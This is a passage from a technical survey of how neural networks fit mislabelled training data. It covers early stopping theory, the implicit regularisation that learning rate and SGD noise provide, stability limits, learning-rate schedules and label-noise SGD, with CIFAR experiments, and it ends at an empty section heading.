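The network can learn the first part quickly because it only has to raise its output for the whole cluster. The second part requires different outputs for nearly identical inputs, which corresponds to small singular values, so it takes far longer to learn. If training stops when the network has learned only the first part, the output is about 0.6 for all five examples, which is closer to +1 than to −1.

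The average also explains the limit on ρ. Labels lie between −1 and 1, so a share ρ of wrong ones can shift a cluster's average by at most 2ρ. The network still picks the right class if its output is off by less than δ/2. With ρ ≤ δ/8, the shift is at most δ/4, which leaves δ/4 for the other errors in the proof. For two classes with labels −1 and +1, δ is 2 and the theorem allows 25% wrong labels. For ten classes spaced evenly between −1 and 1, δ is 2/9 and the limit is only 2.8%. Networks in experiments tolerate far more wrong labels, partly because they have a separate output for each class and because random errors are spread over several wrong classes.

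A second theorem bounds how far the weights move from their random starting values. If the cluster centres are well separated, the weights are at most about √K away at the good stopping point. To fit two examples that lie within r of each other and whose labels differ by δ, they must move at least δ/r, up to constants. The first theorem requires r to be no larger than a small multiple of δ/K², so this distance is of order K² or more. Ignoring constants, for ten clusters the weights move at most about 3 units to learn the true classes and at least 100 to fit a single wrong label. Li and colleagues suggest penalising the distance from the starting weights, which would be a form of ridge regression for networks.

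They measured the Jacobian for 10,000 CIFAR-10 images of aeroplanes and cars and found that only 10 to 20 singular values exceeded a tenth of the largest, both before and after training. Real images thus seem to have few fast directions, as the theorem requires, but this does not show that the images form tight clusters.

The clustering assumption rules out several of the hardest cases. Classes cannot overlap, and no cluster can consist mostly of wrong labels, so the theorem does not cover input-dependent noise that affects a whole group of similar images. Clusters must also be similar in size, which excludes rare subgroups. Because all members of a cluster have the same true class, any label that differs from the majority in its cluster must be wrong. In real data, a correctly labelled but unusual example can look like such an error. The theorem therefore does not show how much early stopping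 harms performance on these unusual examples.

### From early learning to memorisation

Li and colleagues prove that a good stopping point exists, but they do not prove that the network's predictions on new inputs get worse after it. Two other analyses follow training further. In the simpler one, Liu and colleagues use a linear model to prove that early learning and memorisation require neither a deep network nor squared error.

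The inputs come from two Gaussian clouds in p dimensions, centred at v and −v, where v has length 1. The clouds are very wide compared with the distance between their centres, so most of the variation between examples is unrelated to class. A share Δ of the labels is random, and half of those are wrong, so ρ = Δ/2. The number of dimensions is slightly smaller than the number of examples, and both grow without limit. Gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss trains a linear classifier on these data.

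At first the clean majority pulls the weights roughly along v, and accuracy on the mislabelled examples improves. Once that pull has faded, the weights start to move in directions perpendicular to v. The data has so many dimensions that there are enough of these directions for the classifier to eventually memorise every wrong label. The theorem holds for any Δ below 1, and hence any ρ below 0.5, as long as the spread of the clouds along each axis is small enough for that noise rate. It covers much higher noise rates than the theorem for clustered data, but only for random errors and in the limit of infinitely large datasets.

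*On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (Han, Huang and colleagues, 2025) similarly analyses a small convolutional network, but one that learns its own features. In the theorem of Li and colleagues, the weights stay close to their starting values, where the network behaves almost like a linear model. Each input in Han and colleagues' analysis has two patches. One contains a fixed signal μ, with a plus or minus sign that gives the true class, and the other contains random noise unique to that example. Labels flip at random with a probability below one half, which may differ between the two classes.

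The analysis tracks two kinds of number. The signal coefficient measures how strongly the network's filters have aligned with μ. Each training example also has a noise coefficient, which measures how strongly they have aligned with that example's private patch. For a clean example, the two work together, and the score for its given label is roughly

signal coefficient + noise coefficient

For a mislabelled example, the signal points to the other class, so the score is roughly

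noise coefficient − signal coefficient

The network memorises the wrong label once this difference becomes positive.

In the first stage, the clean majority increases the signal coefficient, which stays larger than the noise coefficients. By the end of this stage, the network predicts the true class of every training example, including the mislabelled ones. If training stops there, the test error is extremely small. In the second stage, the noise coefficients of many mislabelled examples become larger than the signal coefficient. By the time the training loss is close to zero, the network has memorised a fixed fraction of the wrong labels, and its test error is at least half the smaller of the two flip rates, or at least 10% when 20% of labels are flipped in each class.

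This lower bound depends on an unusual test set. Each test input contains the noise patch of a randomly chosen training example, with fresh noise added. Han and colleagues do this to imitate irrelevant features that recur in real data, such as a common background. This design also lets a test input directly trigger a memorised wrong label. The theorem therefore shows that memorisation is harmful if new inputs share incidental features with mislabelled training examples, but it doesn't show whether memorisation is harmful otherwise.

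Neither analysis gives a usable stopping rule, because the right time to stop depends on quantities that are unknown in practice, such as signal strength. Han and colleagues recommend using validation accuracy instead. They also observed the same two stages in a standard deep network trained on two classes of CIFAR-10 with 20% of the labels flipped.

### When training to the end is best

In *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) found a model in which memorising wrong labels can be harmless. They calculated the exact conditions under which a kernel method's test error stops falling before training ends. A kernel method uses a fixed similarity function to compare a new input with every training input, then adds up the results using learned weights. Very wide networks whose weights barely move during training behave the same way.

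Each training input is a random point on a sphere in d dimensions, and a rule assigns it +1 or −1 according to which side of a hidden plane it lies on. With probability 1 − ε the label follows the rule. Otherwise a coin toss decides it, and the network can only memorise it as a separate fact. Half of the coin tosses agree with the rule by chance, so the noise rate is ρ = ε/2. The number of training examples n and the dimension d both grow without limit, in a fixed ratio.

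In so many dimensions, two random inputs are almost at right angles. A smooth similarity function then behaves like a constant plus a straight line for every pair of different inputs, and its curved part matters only when an input is compared with itself. Apart from the constant, which has no effect on the limiting errors, the table of similarities between training inputs becomes

μ₁² C + μ⋆² I

Here C contains the ordinary linear similarities and I is the identity matrix. The linear part, of strength μ₁², can learn the rule. The other part, of strength μ⋆², gives each training example an adjustment of its own, which lets the model fit random labels but has no direct effect on new inputs. A single number, the kernel angle, describes the balance between them:

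γ = arctan(μ₁/μ⋆)

A large angle means the linear part dominates. For the Gaussian kernel, exp(−h(1 − x·x′/d)), a larger h makes similarity fall off faster with distance. The kernel's angle falls from about 0.34π at h = 0.5 to 0.255π at h = 1.2 and 0.13π at h = 3.

Without any explicit penalty, every one of these kernels eventually fits all the training labels. Their predictions on new inputs still differ. At the end of training, the fitted share that counts for a new input, in a direction where C has eigenvalue λ, is

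λ/(λ + b), with b = cot²γ

This is the ridge formula with a penalty of b. The private adjustments absorb part of each label, so the linear part fits less of it. A kernel with a small angle therefore has a strong built-in ridge penalty, even though it fits every wrong label.

The best penalty depends on how much of the labels a linear function can predict. That fraction of their variance is a² = 2(1 − ε)²/π, and the rest acts as noise. It is below 1 even with no random labels, because a linear function cannot reproduce labels that jump from −1 to +1. The best penalty is the ratio of the two parts, (1 − a²)/a². Setting b equal to it gives the critical angle:

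γ_c = arctan( [π/(2(1 − ε)²) − 1]^(−1/2) )

| Random labels (ε) | Wrong labels (ρ) | Best penalty | Critical angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 0.94 | 0.255π |
| 20% | 10% | 1.45 | 0.220π |
| 40% | 20% | 3.36 | 0.159π |
| 80% | 40% | 38.3 | 0.051π |

If the kernel angle is above the critical angle γ_c, the built-in penalty is too weak. Test error falls and then rises as the model fits the random labels, so early stopping helps. Below γ_c, the penalty is too strong. Test error falls throughout training, but the final model is worse than one with a better-balanced kernel. At γ_c, the fully trained model has memorised every random label, but stopping earlier would not have lowered its test error, and no other kernel in the family reaches a test error as low at any stopping time. As labels become noisier, γ_c shrinks, so early stopping helps a wider range of kernels.

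The critical angle does not depend on the number of examples per dimension or on the size of the random starting weights. It also stays the same if the inputs vary more in some directions than in others, as long as the rule is not biased towards any direction. In simulations with a Gaussian kernel in up to 4,000 dimensions, the error curves matched the formulas.

Above γ_c, the best stopping time still cannot match optimally tuned ridge. Ridge adds its penalty to the built-in one, so the user can make up exactly what is missing in every direction at once. Stopping at time τ has the same effect as an extra penalty of

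(λ + b)/(exp(τ(λ + b)) − 1)

which varies with λ. Suppose 10% of the labels are random and b = 0.2, so that the missing penalty is 0.74. At τ = 1, early stopping amounts to a penalty of 0.69 where λ = 0.5 but only 0.14 where λ = 3. Stopping sooner would raise the second value but make the first too large. At or below γ_c, the best extra penalty is zero and the best stopping time is the end of training, so the two methods give the same model. This advantage for ridge again relies on a rule with no preferred direction, as in the work of Stark and Steinberger, so it does not contradict Wu and colleagues.

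The benefit of early stopping can be very small. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová mapped it for a kernel angle of 0.2π and found none until about 26% of the labels were random (13% wrong). Beyond that point, the contour lines on their map mark reductions in test error of 0.1 to 0.4 percentage points. But this kernel has a substantial built-in penalty. With b = 0.01, 10% random labels and as many examples as dimensions, their formulas give a test error of about 37% at the end of training. Stopping near τ = 1 lowers it to about 28.5%, compared with 28.4% for tuned ridge. Early stopping is therefore valuable when a model has little other regularisation, and it can then nearly match tuned ridge.

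Their model also reproduces the delayed generalisation that Liu and Lu observed in modular addition. With large random starting weights, the kernel method can memorise the random labels well before its test error stops falling, even though it learns no features.

The disagreement with Han and colleagues about the end of training is largely due to differences in the test inputs. In the kernel model, a new input is almost at right angles to every training input, so it is too far from any memorised example to be affected by it. In the convolutional model, test inputs reuse noise patches from the training set, including those of mislabelled examples. Real data probably fall between these cases, since a new photograph may be nearly identical to a mislabelled one or resemble none of them.

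The kernel analysis does not explain deep networks, which change their measure of similarity as they learn. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová began with experiments on CIFAR-10 in which large networks hardly got worse after fitting random labels. Their theory proves that such behaviour is possible, but it does not show that training brings these networks close to the critical balance, or which features of their size and design would do so.

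## Theory of learning rate and gradient noise

In the linear models behind the theory of early stopping, the outcome of training depends almost entirely on the sum of the learning rates, so these models cannot show whether a high rate itself protects against wrong labels. Such protection could come from the finite size of the steps, the randomness of small batches or the changing curvature of a neural network's loss. Work on all three separates the effect of raising the learning rate, which strengthens the implicit regularisation of SGD, from that of lowering it, which weakens this regularisation and helps only by slowing learning.

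### Low rates only delay memorisation

A linear model fits much of its label noise in shallow directions, such as one with curvature λ = 0.01. At a learning rate of η = 0.1, gradient descent fits 63% of this direction in 1,000 steps. At η = 0.01, it takes 10,000 steps to fit the same share. A comparison at 1,000 steps would make the model trained at the lower rate seem far more resistant to wrong labels, because it has fitted only 10% of the direction by then.

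For a fixed number of steps, a low learning rate is a form of early stopping. The run of 1,000 steps at 0.01 ends almost exactly where a run at 0.1 would be after 100 steps, but takes ten times as much computation. Extending the run removes the protection against label noise.

### The penalty that finite steps add

In *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021) derived what larger steps add. They start from a result by Barrett and Dherin for full-batch training. Gradient flow changes direction continuously as the gradient changes. If it starts at weights w and runs for a time η, it ends at approximately

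w − η∇L + (η²/2) H∇L

Here L is the training loss and H is its Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. One step of gradient descent keeps its initial direction throughout and ends at w − η∇L, so it lacks the last term. Since H∇L is half the gradient of ‖∇L‖², a flow would end at the same place as the step if its loss were

L + (η/4)‖∇L‖²

Gradient descent with finite steps therefore behaves as if its loss included a penalty on steep places.

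For SGD, split the training set into m batches with losses L₁ to L_m and use each batch once per epoch. Each update changes the weights at which SGD computes the later gradients. To second order in η, the weights move over one epoch by

−η Σⱼ ∇Lⱼ + η² Σ_{k<j} Hⱼ∇Lₖ

The second sum depends on the order of the batches. Every order has a reverse, in which j and k swap places, so the average over all orders is half the sum over all pairs of different batches. Gradient flow over the same time, mη, would give half the sum over all pairs, including each batch paired with itself. On average, SGD therefore lacks one term (η²/2)Hⱼ∇Lⱼ for each batch. Each of these terms is a quarter of η² times the gradient of ‖∇Lⱼ‖², so the average path of SGD follows gradient flow on the modified loss

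L + (η/4m) Σₖ ‖∇Lₖ‖²

The penalty is proportional to the learning rate, so cutting η by a factor of ten makes it ten times weaker. Its dependence on the batch size b appears when the examples are also shuffled between batches. If b is much smaller than the training set, the penalty is on average about

(η/4)‖∇L‖² + (η/4b) Γ

where Γ is the mean squared distance between one example's gradient and the average gradient. When batches are small and examples disagree strongly, the term with Γ dominates. Doubling the batch size then weakens the regularisation about as much as halving the learning rate.

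Wrong labels are a source of such disagreement. Take again a cluster of five nearly identical examples with labels (1, 1, 1, 1, −1), and suppose that a tiny network's output for all of them is the product uv of two weights. The squared error is lowest at uv = 0.6, where the labels still differ from the output by 0.64 on average after squaring. With a batch size of one and half the squared error as the loss, the penalty there is

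0.16 η (u² + v²)

This penalty is weight decay, although no explicit weight-decay term was added. Weights of 3 and 0.2 give the right product, but SGD drifts from there towards two equal weights of about 0.77, which lower the penalty from 1.45η to 0.19η. If all five labels were correct, every example's gradient would be zero at uv = 1 and the penalty would vanish. The wrong label therefore supplies some of the regularisation as long as the network has not fitted it.

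A larger network can fit the noisy labels, and the penalty then disappears. Smith and colleagues note that when a model can interpolate its training set, the original and modified losses have the same global minima, because every batch gradient is zero there. The penalty therefore cannot rule out memorisation, but it can influence how the network gets to interpolation and which of the many interpolating solutions it reaches.

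*Three Factors Influencing Minima in SGD* (2017) trained small networks on MNIST with 25% or 50% random labels until they fitted at least 99.9% of those labels. Although all these networks had memorised the noise, those trained with a higher ratio of learning rate to batch size predicted better on validation data.

Smith and colleagues tested their theory by adding the penalty to the loss explicitly. They trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for 6,400 epochs at constant learning rates, with batches of 32. Without the explicit penalty, test accuracy was highest at a rate of 2⁻⁶ (about 0.016), 16 times the rate that gave the highest training accuracy. At a lower rate of 2⁻⁹, adding the penalty raised test accuracy significantly, and the best penalty strength was also 2⁻⁶. With the penalty, the same learning rate was best for both training and test accuracy. Most of the benefit of a high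 rate in this network seems to come from the penalty.

They also separated the effect of step size from that of batch randomness. In one variant, they used each batch for 16 small consecutive updates instead of one large one. To first order, this injects the same amount of randomness, but the smaller steps weaken the penalty. The best test accuracy fell from 93.5% to 88.8%, even though the variant made 16 times as many updates.

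These experiments used correct labels, so they support the mechanism but do not measure its effect on label noise. The derivation also assumes that mη is small. In the CIFAR-10 runs, m was about 1,560, so mη was about 24 at the best learning rate. Smith and colleagues call the assumption extreme and acknowledge that higher-order terms may matter. Their formula describes an average over batch orders rather than a single run. *On discretisation drift and smoothness regularisation in neural network training* (2023) derives a version for the exact sequence of batches. Smith and colleagues' formula does not apply at learning rates high enough to make training oscillate, which require a different theory.

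### The stability limit

Near a minimum, each step of gradient descent multiplies the remaining distance along a direction of curvature λ by 1 − ηλ. At η = 0.1 and λ = 15, the factor is −0.5, so the weights jump back and forth across the minimum but get closer every time. At λ = 25 it is −1.5, and every jump is larger than the last. Gradient descent can therefore settle only where

sharpness ≤ 2/η

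Sharpness is the largest curvature of the training loss at a point, given by the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian. Gradient descent with learning rate η is stable only at minima whose sharpness is below 2/η. Reducing η from 0.1 to 0.001 raises this limit from 20 to 2,000, so gradient descent can settle at sharper minima that it would have moved away from at the higher rate.

*Stable Minima Cannot Overfit in Univariate ReLU Networks* (Qiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) summarises evidence that sharpness tends to rise during full-batch training until it reaches about 2/η, and then hovers there. Researchers call this the edge of stability.

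The table compares learning rates by fitted share and strength of regularisation. With enough extra steps, a lower learning rate reaches the same fitted share, but the extra steps don't restore the regularisation penalty or the limit on sharpness.

| Learning rate | Steps | Fitted share at λ = 0.01 | Penalty factor (η/4) | Limit on sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 63% | 0.025 | 20 |
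| 0.01 | 1,000 | 10% | 0.0025 | 200 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 63% | 0.0025 | 200 |
| 0.001 | 100,000 | 63% | 0.00025 | 2,000 |

The limit protects against wrong labels only if fitting them requires a sharp solution. Qiao and colleagues proved that it does in a simple case, regression with squared error using a network with a single number as input and one hidden layer of any width. The hidden units are ReLUs, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged, so the network's output f(x) is a chain of straight segments. Each label is the true value plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ.

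For any stable solution, they bound the total bending of f:

∫ |f″(x)| g(x) dx ≤ 1/η − 1/2 + x_max √(2L)

For a piecewise linear function, the integral adds up the changes in slope, each multiplied by a weight g(x). This weight is largest in the middle of the data and falls towards zero at the ends. The inputs lie between −x_max and x_max. L is the training loss, so the last term is zero for a network that fits every label.

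To fit noisy labels exactly, f has to zigzag. Suppose the true function is zero and the n inputs are evenly spaced. The gap between neighbours is proportional to 1/n and their labels differ by about σ, so the slopes are of order σn. The slope changes by a similar amount at almost all n points, so the total bending is of order σn². Qiao and colleagues proved that, with high probability, every interpolating function bends at least this much. A stable network therefore cannot fit all the noisy labels unless η is of order 1/n² or smaller.

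For example, with 101 inputs between −1 and 1 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, joining the points with straight lines gives a weighted bending of about 180, so this function can be stable only at learning rates below about 0.006. With 1,001 inputs, the threshold is about 0.00006. Interpolating more data therefore requires a lower learning rate, but for any fixed number of examples, interpolation becomes possible once the rate has decayed far enough.

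In this setting, stable networks also estimate the true function with a squared error that falls as n^(−4/5) in the interior of the data, which is close to the best possible rate. Kernel methods can do no better than n^(−2/3) in the worst case. The result for stable networks requires gradient descent to find a stable solution whose training loss is no higher than that of the true function, which Qiao and colleagues checked in simulations but did not prove. Test error in their simulations fell and then rose as the learning rate η increased. If η is too high, training may diverge, or the stable functions may be too smooth to follow the true one.

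Squared error, the loss in this setting, stays equally curved as the network's output approaches the label. In classification with cross-entropy, the curvature with respect to the margin is p(1 − p), where p is the probability the network gives to the label, so it falls from 0.25 at p = 0.5 to about 0.01 at p = 0.99. A classifier could therefore memorise a wrong label and then reduce the sharpness by becoming very confident in it. It would still have to pass through the more strongly curved region first, so a high learning rate might hinder memorisation, but the theorem does not establish this.

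*Taking a Big Step* (2025) applies a similar stability argument to denoising score matching, a method for training generative models. There are no labels, so memorisation here means reproducing the training examples. With a large enough learning rate and little added noise, SGD cannot stably converge to a solution whose training error is close to the minimum.

### The guarantee in many dimensions

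*Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality* (Liang, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) proves that the guarantee for one-dimensional inputs weakens quickly as the number of dimensions grows. Photographs have thousands of dimensions. With multiple inputs, each hidden unit is active on one side of a flat boundary. The stability condition again limits the total size of the units' weights, but it multiplies each unit's contribution by a factor that includes the square of the share of examples that activate it. A unit that is active for one example in a thousand hardly counts, so it can have very large weights without making the solution sharp.

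In many dimensions, a boundary can easily cut off only a few examples. If the inputs are spread evenly over a d-dimensional ball of radius 1, a unit whose boundary lies at distance t from the centre counts in proportion to (1 − t)^(d+2). At t = 0.5, this factor is 1/8 in one dimension and 1/4,096 in ten. A network can therefore use many rarely active units to fit the noise in small groups of examples.

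Liang, Qiao and colleagues studied the generalisation gap, the difference between training error and expected error on new data. Across all stable solutions, the worst gap shrinks to zero as the number of training examples n grows, but for some data in d dimensions it shrinks no faster than n^(−2/(d+1)). Halving the gap at this rate takes about 45 times as much data in ten dimensions and about 47 million times as much in fifty. When weight decay keeps the weights small, the gap shrinks at about n^(−1/4) in any number of dimensions, so 16 times as much data is enough to halve it.

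Their simulation used 512 noisy examples of a simple linear function with ten inputs. At η = 0.9 without weight decay, the network settled at the edge of stability, with a sharpness of about 2.2. Each hidden unit was active for at most a tenth of the examples, yet the units' weights remained large. The mean squared error was 1.105, about the same as the variance of the noise, so the network had overfitted despite its high learning rate. At η = 0.01 with weight decay, the error was 0.055. The two runs differed in both settings, so they don't isolate the effect of the learning rate, but the first shows that reaching the edge of stability doesn't by itself prevent overfitting.

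How the data are arranged matters more than the number of inputs. In *Generalization Below the Edge of Stability*, Liang, Cloninger and colleagues (2025) studied inputs lying in a mixture of balls with only m dimensions each, inside a much larger space. The bound on the gap then shrinks as n^(−1/(2m+4)), regardless of the larger space's dimension. At the other extreme, they placed all the inputs on the surface of a sphere, where a flat boundary can separate any single point from the rest, and constructed networks that fit every label and still satisfy the stability condition.

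Photographs probably vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels, which would bring them closer to the favourable case. The theory also suggests that a high learning rate protects against some wrong labels in a dataset more than others. If a mislabelled picture has many similar neighbours, a boundary can't easily isolate it, so its wrong label should be harder to fit. An unusual picture is easier to isolate, whether its label is right or wrong.

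### A high rate followed by decay

Starting with a high learning rate and reducing it later often gives better test accuracy than using a low rate throughout. Li, Wei and Ma (2019) offered an explanation in *Towards Explaining the Regularization Effect of Initial Large Learning Rate*. Their starting point was a CIFAR-10 result in which a network with an initial rate of 0.01 had higher training and validation accuracy than one starting at 0.1 for the first 60 epochs, but fell behind it once the rates decayed.

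They argue that the learning rate changes the order in which a network learns patterns. They constructed data with two classes and two kinds of pattern. The broad pattern is simple enough for a linear classifier, but so noisy that learning it accurately takes many examples. The narrow pattern consists of three nearly identical directions, with the middle one belonging to one class and the outer two to the other. It has little noise, so the network can learn it from a few examples, but it must arrange its hidden units precisely to tell the directions apart.

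In a simplified version, 20% of the examples contain only the broad pattern, 20% contain only the narrow one and 60% contain both. A network with a low learning rate quickly learns the narrow pattern, which lets it classify 80% of the examples. The loss on those examples is then so small that they contribute little to learning the broad pattern, which the network must learn from the remaining 20%. At a high rate, random changes keep disrupting the weights that the narrow pattern requires. The network therefore learns the broad pattern first, from 80% of the examples, and learns the narrow one after the rate decays.

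Li, Wei and Ma proved that a high initial learning rate gives a smaller final test error than a low one, by a factor of about √(d/N), ignoring constants and logarithms, where N is the number of examples and d is the dimension of each pattern. The proof assumes a very wide network with one hidden layer, in which only the first layer's weights are trainable. It also assumes weight decay and replaces the randomness of small batches with Gaussian noise of equal strength in every direction.

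They reproduced the effect by adding a small, easily memorised patch to CIFAR-10 images. About 20% of the images had no patch, 16% showed only a patch and 64% had both. With a low initial rate, the network learned the patch almost at once and reached 70% accuracy on ordinary validation images, compared with about 83% when it trained on the original dataset. With a high initial rate, it hardly learned the patch until the rate decayed at epoch 30. In a separate test on unmodified images, adding noise inside a network trained at a low rate, and reducing that noise over time, raised validation accuracy by 4.72 percentage points. This suggests that the benefit of the high rate comes partly from the noise it creates.

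All the labels in this theory are correct, and the narrow pattern is useful on new data. A wrong label resembles that pattern in one respect, because fitting a single exception also takes a precise adjustment that large random changes would disrupt. If the analogy holds, a high learning rate should also delay memorisation of wrong labels. But the theory gives no reason to expect the delay to continue after the rate decays, since the decay is what allows the network to learn patterns of this kind. A schedule that works well with correct labels may therefore help a network learn the broad patterns better but also allow it to memorise errors at the end.

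### One pass or many

Decay has a very different effect if the network sees each example only once. Suppose a model has to estimate the average label of a group of similar examples. The true label is +1, but 40% of the given labels are −1, so the average is 0.2 and the variance 0.96. The model keeps an estimate w and updates it with each new label y:

w ← w − η(w − y)

At a constant learning rate η, the estimate eventually fluctuates around 0.2 with a variance of 0.96η/(2 − η). At η = 0.1, the standard deviation is 0.22, so the estimate has the wrong sign almost a fifth of the time. At η = 0.001, the standard deviation is 0.02 and the sign is practically always right. Lowering the rate averages the estimate over many more labels, so the errors cancel out.

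*Optimal Learning Rate Schedules under Functional Scaling Laws* develops this into a theory of schedules for single-pass training. It uses a kernel model with noisy labels. Let t be the sum of all the learning rates up to the present step and tⱼ the sum up to step j. Apart from constant factors, the expected error beyond the unavoidable minimum is

S(t) + Σⱼ K(t − tⱼ) ηⱼ²

S is the part of the true pattern that the model has yet to learn. Each step adds noise in proportion to the square of its learning rate, and K describes how later training erases that noise. A high rate speeds up learning and erases old noise faster, but adds more new noise. The best schedule uses high rates while there is still much to learn and low rates near the end, when little time remains to erase new noise.

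When to start the decay depends on the difficulty of the task. In the theory, S falls as t^(−s) and K as t^(−(2−1/q)), so a small s means a hard task, while q describes how quickly the model forgets noise. If s is greater than 1 − 1/q, the learning rate should fall from the beginning. If s is smaller, the rate should stay at the highest stable value for most of the run, as in a warmup-stable-decay schedule. In both cases, the rate during the decay should be proportional to the remaining time raised to the power 2q − 1. For q = 2 the exponent is 3, so halfway through the decay the rate is an eighth of its peak.

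The schedule's exact shape matters little as long as the learning rate falls fast enough at the end. A cosine schedule approaches zero as the square of the remaining time, which is too slow for the best rate of improvement when q is above 3. With a suitable schedule, the excess error falls towards zero as the run gets longer, even though the label noise does not decrease.

Label errors no longer average out over repeated passes, because the same errors return in every epoch. Suppose a mislabelled example has a feature that no other example has. If each pass closes 1% of the remaining gap between the model's output and the wrong label, 100 passes close 63% of the original gap. Correct labels on other examples cannot undo this change, because those examples don't use the feature.

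Over repeated passes through the data, learning-rate decay has opposing effects on memorisation. It slows all learning, including the fitting of wrong labels, but it also reduces the update noise that disrupts precise adjustments, weakens the implicit penalty on the size of batch gradients and raises the sharpness at which training becomes unstable. In a linear model that is already stable, only the slowdown matters, so decay delays memorisation. In a deep network, the other effects may outweigh the slowdown and let the network fit labels it could not fit before, but theory alone does not establish whether they do.

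The stability limit itself also depends on whether training reuses examples. Ranade and Sahai (2026) show this in *The Fourth Quadrant* with linear regression and no label noise. In their simplest case, a single training example has a useful part of squared length γ, which reveals the label, and an irrelevant part of squared length D. If training reuses the example, the learning rate must stay below 2/(γ + D). The best rate for a single step is

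γ/(γ² + D)

For γ = 1,000 and D = 50,000, this is about 24 times the limit. A smaller step that fits the training label exactly only reduces the test error to 96% of that of a model that always predicts zero. The best step reduces it to 5%, but overshoots so far that the squared error on the training example is over 2,000 times that of the zero model. A second step of this size on the same example would make that error far larger. Single-pass training therefore allows learning rates that would be unstable over many epochs, and a model that fits its training labels badly may still predict new examples well.

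### Fixed wrong labels and fresh label noise

Papers often use "label noise" both for wrong labels already in a dataset and for noise that researchers add on purpose to improve a model. Wrong labels in the dataset stay the same throughout training. In label-noise SGD, the algorithm changes labels at random at every step, so an example may have a wrong label in one epoch and its original label in the next.

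Damian, Ma and Lee (2021) analysed fresh noise in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*. At each step, their algorithm adds either +σ or −σ to the label of every example in the batch. They proved that, once it starts near a solution that fits the original labels, it moves towards a stationary point of the loss plus a penalty, which for small learning rates is approximately

(ησ²/4b) × (sum of the curvatures in all directions)

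The noise keeps the weights moving around the minimum. This movement raises the loss more where the surface curves more strongly, so over time the weights drift towards flatter solutions. Once ordinary SGD reaches a point that fits every label exactly, every gradient is zero and the weights stop moving, so they cannot drift in this way.

In the earlier two-weight network, the curvatures add up to u² + v², so fresh noise with a variance of 0.64 and a batch size of one gives a penalty of 0.16η(u² + v²). This equals the penalty from the single wrong label in the cluster of five. Until a network fits its fixed wrong labels, they regularise it much as fresh noise would. A large network can fit fixed errors and remove their effect, but fresh noise continues throughout training.

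At higher rates, the penalty grows faster than the curvature. For a direction of curvature λ, the exact form replaces λ/4 with

−(1/2η) log(1 − ηλ/2)

At η = 0.1, this is 0.53 instead of 0.5 for λ = 2, but 11.5 instead of 4.5 for λ = 18, and it becomes infinite at the stability limit, λ = 2/η = 20. The theorem does not extend to that limit, but the formula suggests that the gradient-noise penalty and the stability limit are closely related.

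Fresh noise also keeps a classifier from becoming too confident. Suppose there are two classes and each label has a 10% chance of being flipped at each step. If the network gives an example's original label a probability of 0.99, that label pulls the probability up with a strength of 0.01, while a flipped label pulls it down with a strength of 0.99. Weighted by how often they occur, these pulls are 0.009 and 0.099, so the probability falls until they balance at 0.9.

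Huang, Han and colleagues (2025) use this kind of restraint in *How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization*. Their model is similar to the two-patch model of Han and colleagues, with a signal in one patch and private noise in the other, but all the original labels are correct and the signal is weak. They proved that standard gradient descent drives the training loss close to zero by memorising the private noise, while its test error stays at or above 0.24. When a small share of the labels flips at every step, the private noise can have only a limited effect on the network while the signal keeps growing. The training loss never becomes small, but the test error is close to zero if the number of input dimensions is much larger than the square of the number of examples.

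Label noise that is redrawn at each step can also help on real images. In *On the Learning Dynamics of Two-layer Linear Networks with Label Noise SGD*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 for 160 epochs at a learning rate of 0.1, without weight decay or momentum. Flipping 5%, 10% or 20% of the labels at each step improved test accuracy by around 1.5 percentage points. In a two-layer linear network, they traced the benefit to random oscillations in the second layer, which shrink the first layer's weights until the network begins to learn features.

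Wei, Ren and Du (2023), in *On the Synergy Between Label Noise and Learning Rate Annealing*, proved that for certain kinds of data a network needs both label-noise SGD and a decaying learning rate to generalise well. As in the theory of Li, Wei and Ma, the reason is the order in which the network learns its features.

These results do not mean that wrong labels in a dataset are beneficial, or that fresh noise corrects them. If an example's given label is wrong, flipping it on 10% of visits leaves it wrong on the other 90%. A two-class network that can adjust to each example separately will then learn to assign the wrong class a probability of 0.9 instead of nearly 1. Fresh noise can make the network less confident in its error and steer it towards flatter solutions, but only the other examples provide information about the true class.

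## Experiments on learning rates and schedules

In theory, lowering the learning rate slows the fitting of wrong labels, but it also removes the disturbance that may have kept the network from fitting them at all. In most experiments with SGD on photographs, the second effect is stronger. Networks memorise more at a low rate than at a high one, and memorisation speeds up when a high rate decays. But Rolnick and colleagues found that the best rate fell as labels became noisier, and differences in experimental design explain only part of this conflict.

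### Constant rates

Tanaka and colleagues trained a 32-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 with symmetric label noise, using SGD with momentum, a small weight decay and batches of 128. They compared constant learning rates of 0.2 and 0.02, and only the run at the lower rate lost test accuracy as training went on.

Slower learning cannot explain why accuracy fell only in the run with the lower learning rate, 0.02. The sum of its learning rates over 120 epochs was a tenth of the high-rate run's. If the network behaved like a linear model, the low-rate run should have ended roughly where the high-rate run was after 12 epochs, and so should have memorised less.

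Kang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Unleashing the Potential of Regularization Strategies in Learning with Noisy Labels*, trained an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-100 with 80% symmetric noise, at a constant learning rate of either 0.1 or 0.001, and tracked the loss on clean and mislabelled examples separately. At 0.1, the loss on clean examples fell while the loss on mislabelled ones stayed high. At 0.001, the network fitted the wrong labels faster, despite the lower rate. The separate losses are more direct evidence than a test-accuracy curve because they show which labels the network was fitting.

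A high rate probably gives much less protection against errors that follow a pattern. In another experiment, Tanaka and colleagues replaced the CIFAR-10 labels with new ones, made by clustering the images according to the features of a network pretrained on ImageNet, and 37.5% of the new labels were wrong. A network trained on them reached a lower training loss than one trained with symmetric noise and only 27% wrong labels, but it was less accurate on test images. The clustering gave similar images the same wrong label, so the network could learn the errors as general patterns.

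### Memorisation after the rate falls

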